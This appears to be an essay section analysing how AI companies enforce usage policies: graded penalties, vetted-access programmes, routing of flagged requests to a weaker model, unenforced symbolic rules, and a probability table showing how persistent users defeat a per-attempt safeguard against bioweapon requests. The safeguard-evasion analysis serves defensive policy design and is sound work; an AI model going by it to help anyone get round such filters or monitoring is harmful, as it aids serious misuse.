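A company that can only ban people will hesitate to punish small violations, so most will go unpunished. Lighter penalties can deter more violations. Suppose a one-day suspension counts as a penalty of 5 units and a permanent ban as 100. If the company is confident enough to suspend people for 40% of violations but to ban them for only 1%, the expected penalty per violation is 0.40 × 5 = 2 units with suspensions and 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit with bans. These numbers are invented, but a rare, heavy penalty also had little effect in the red-light experiments.

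Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists graded responses to violations by developers who use its Gemini models: an email to discuss the problem, temporary limits, a temporary suspension and, as a last resort, permanent closure. OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

Early warnings show a serious offender that the company is watching, and give that person time to open another account before staff have gathered enough evidence. So it makes sense to skip the warning for someone who seeks help with a biological weapon. Even a temporary penalty can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic may put a whole organisation on hold, including members whose accounts are in good standing, much as ICML's rejections affected co-authors.

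Wider access for vetted users would help the people whom strict safeguards burden most. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access for security work, and a similar programme for the life sciences. In April 2026 it withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction therefore had a credible purpose, though outsiders could dispute how much it achieved.

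In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). This resembles a partial answer, because someone whose harmless question trips the safeguard can still get a useful reply. But it raises the same question of honesty, because users who don't know about the switch may conclude that the model is bad, when they could have rephrased the question or applied for access.

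Vetting tends to favour people with an employer and the right documents. In Anthropic's programme, companies on the enterprise plan can apply for all three access levels, but independent researchers can apply only for Defense Access. Some applicants may refuse to identify themselves, as most people did when AgeGuardian asked for an identity document, though a professional has more to gain from access than a film viewer does. Vetting also gives people a reason to steal approved accounts, and a vetted person can still do harm.

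### Three million evasions or 90 dangerous people

All six changes could reduce evasion on average, which would be a great success for some rules but would hardly matter for others. A hypothetical company with 100 million users would not be especially large, since ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

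Suppose 10 million of the 100 million users want something an everyday rule forbids, such as erotica, and 6 million of them get round the rule. The company then drops its silliest restrictions, refuses fewer harmless requests and gives honest reasons. The number of people evading the rule falls by half, to 3 million. If each violation does a little harm, the company has prevented about half of the harm.

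Now suppose that 100 other users, or one in a million, want help to build a biological weapon. A fairer policy might persuade ten of them to give up. The company's total number of evaders would still fall from about 6 million to about 3 million, and its managers could consider the policy a success even though 90 people were still seeking help with a weapon.

Whether those 90 succeed depends on the safeguard. If it blocks a share b of attempts, and each person makes n attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

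1 − bⁿ.

| Safeguard | Attempts per person | Chance that a person succeeds | Expected successes among 90 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks 99% of attempts | 100 | 63% | 57 |
| Blocks 99%, with a ban after five attempts | 5 | 5% | 4 |
| Blocks 99.99% of attempts | 100 | 1% | 1 |

If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts, most people who try 100 times would get at least one answer past it, though they would still be a long way from having a weapon. Banning people after five attempts helps a great deal, provided they can't open new accounts. These estimates assume that each attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Success would be more likely if people learned from their failures, and less likely if the safeguard recognised the subject however they phrased the request.

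Safeguards against severe misuse have to work on people who fully understand the rule, reject it and have plenty of time to get around it. Better explanations won't stop them. Accurate filters, monitoring across accounts, quick bans and limits on who can use the most dangerous abilities might stop them on the company's own service, but these measures cannot stop anyone from switching to an open-weight model that never refuses.

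Public consent still matters a little here. If a filter keeps blocking a biologist's legitimate work, the biologist may look for a way round it, and the company then has to tell those attempts apart from a terrorist's. Fewer mistaken refusals would make the dangerous attempts easier to spot. But the company should judge these safeguards by how often they fail against skilled and persistent testers, not by how often the average user evades them.

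### The case for rules that nobody enforces

Rules that a company can't enforce may also be worth keeping. A written rule can state a norm, just as Bilz and Nadler argued that laws can, and most people in the red-light experiments obeyed even though there was no penalty for disobeying. If a marketing team considers using Claude to write fake reviews, an employee who objects can point to Anthropic's ban. That may end the discussion, even if Anthropic would never have found out.

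Written rules also help to assign responsibility. Anthropic makes users responsible for the actions of AI agents they build or deploy, and requires a qualified person to be accountable for high-risk decisions such as rejecting a tenant. If a landlord lets Claude reject tenants without any human check, the policy is evidence that the landlord should have known this wasn't allowed, though it doesn't settle who is liable in court.

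A rule can also become enforceable later. OpenAI may not know that an account belongs to a romance scammer until a victim or a journalist comes forward. With a ban on fraud already in place, it can then close the account at once. If it had deleted the ban because it wasn't being enforced, it would have to write a new rule after the fact, which would look more arbitrary.

These are good reasons to keep some unenforced rules, but a rule that almost everyone breaks lets a company punish whomever it likes. OpenAI now forbids "unsolicited safety testing", although its president once praised public testing of its models. If the company tolerated thousands of hobbyists and then banned one who had embarrassed it, people could reasonably suspect the rule was a pretext. Liability rules can also serve the company more than the public, by shifting blame to users for harms that a better safeguard would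 have prevented.

A company could keep its symbolic rules and openly mark which ones its models enforce, which can lead to people losing their accounts and which it mostly relies on users to keep. The labels would show cheats which rules are rarely checked, but a student whose chatbot has just written an essay has already found that out. Admitting that a rule is weakly enforced may not make it seem pointless either, since many British children saw a point in age checks that they knew to be weak.

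No AI company appears to have published a test of such labels. A company could show them to a random half of its new users, but it would struggle to measure the effect from its own records, because it can't see violations of many of the rules it can't enforce. It would have to survey users anonymously about whether they had broken the rules, or work with a school that could compare the essays its students handed in.
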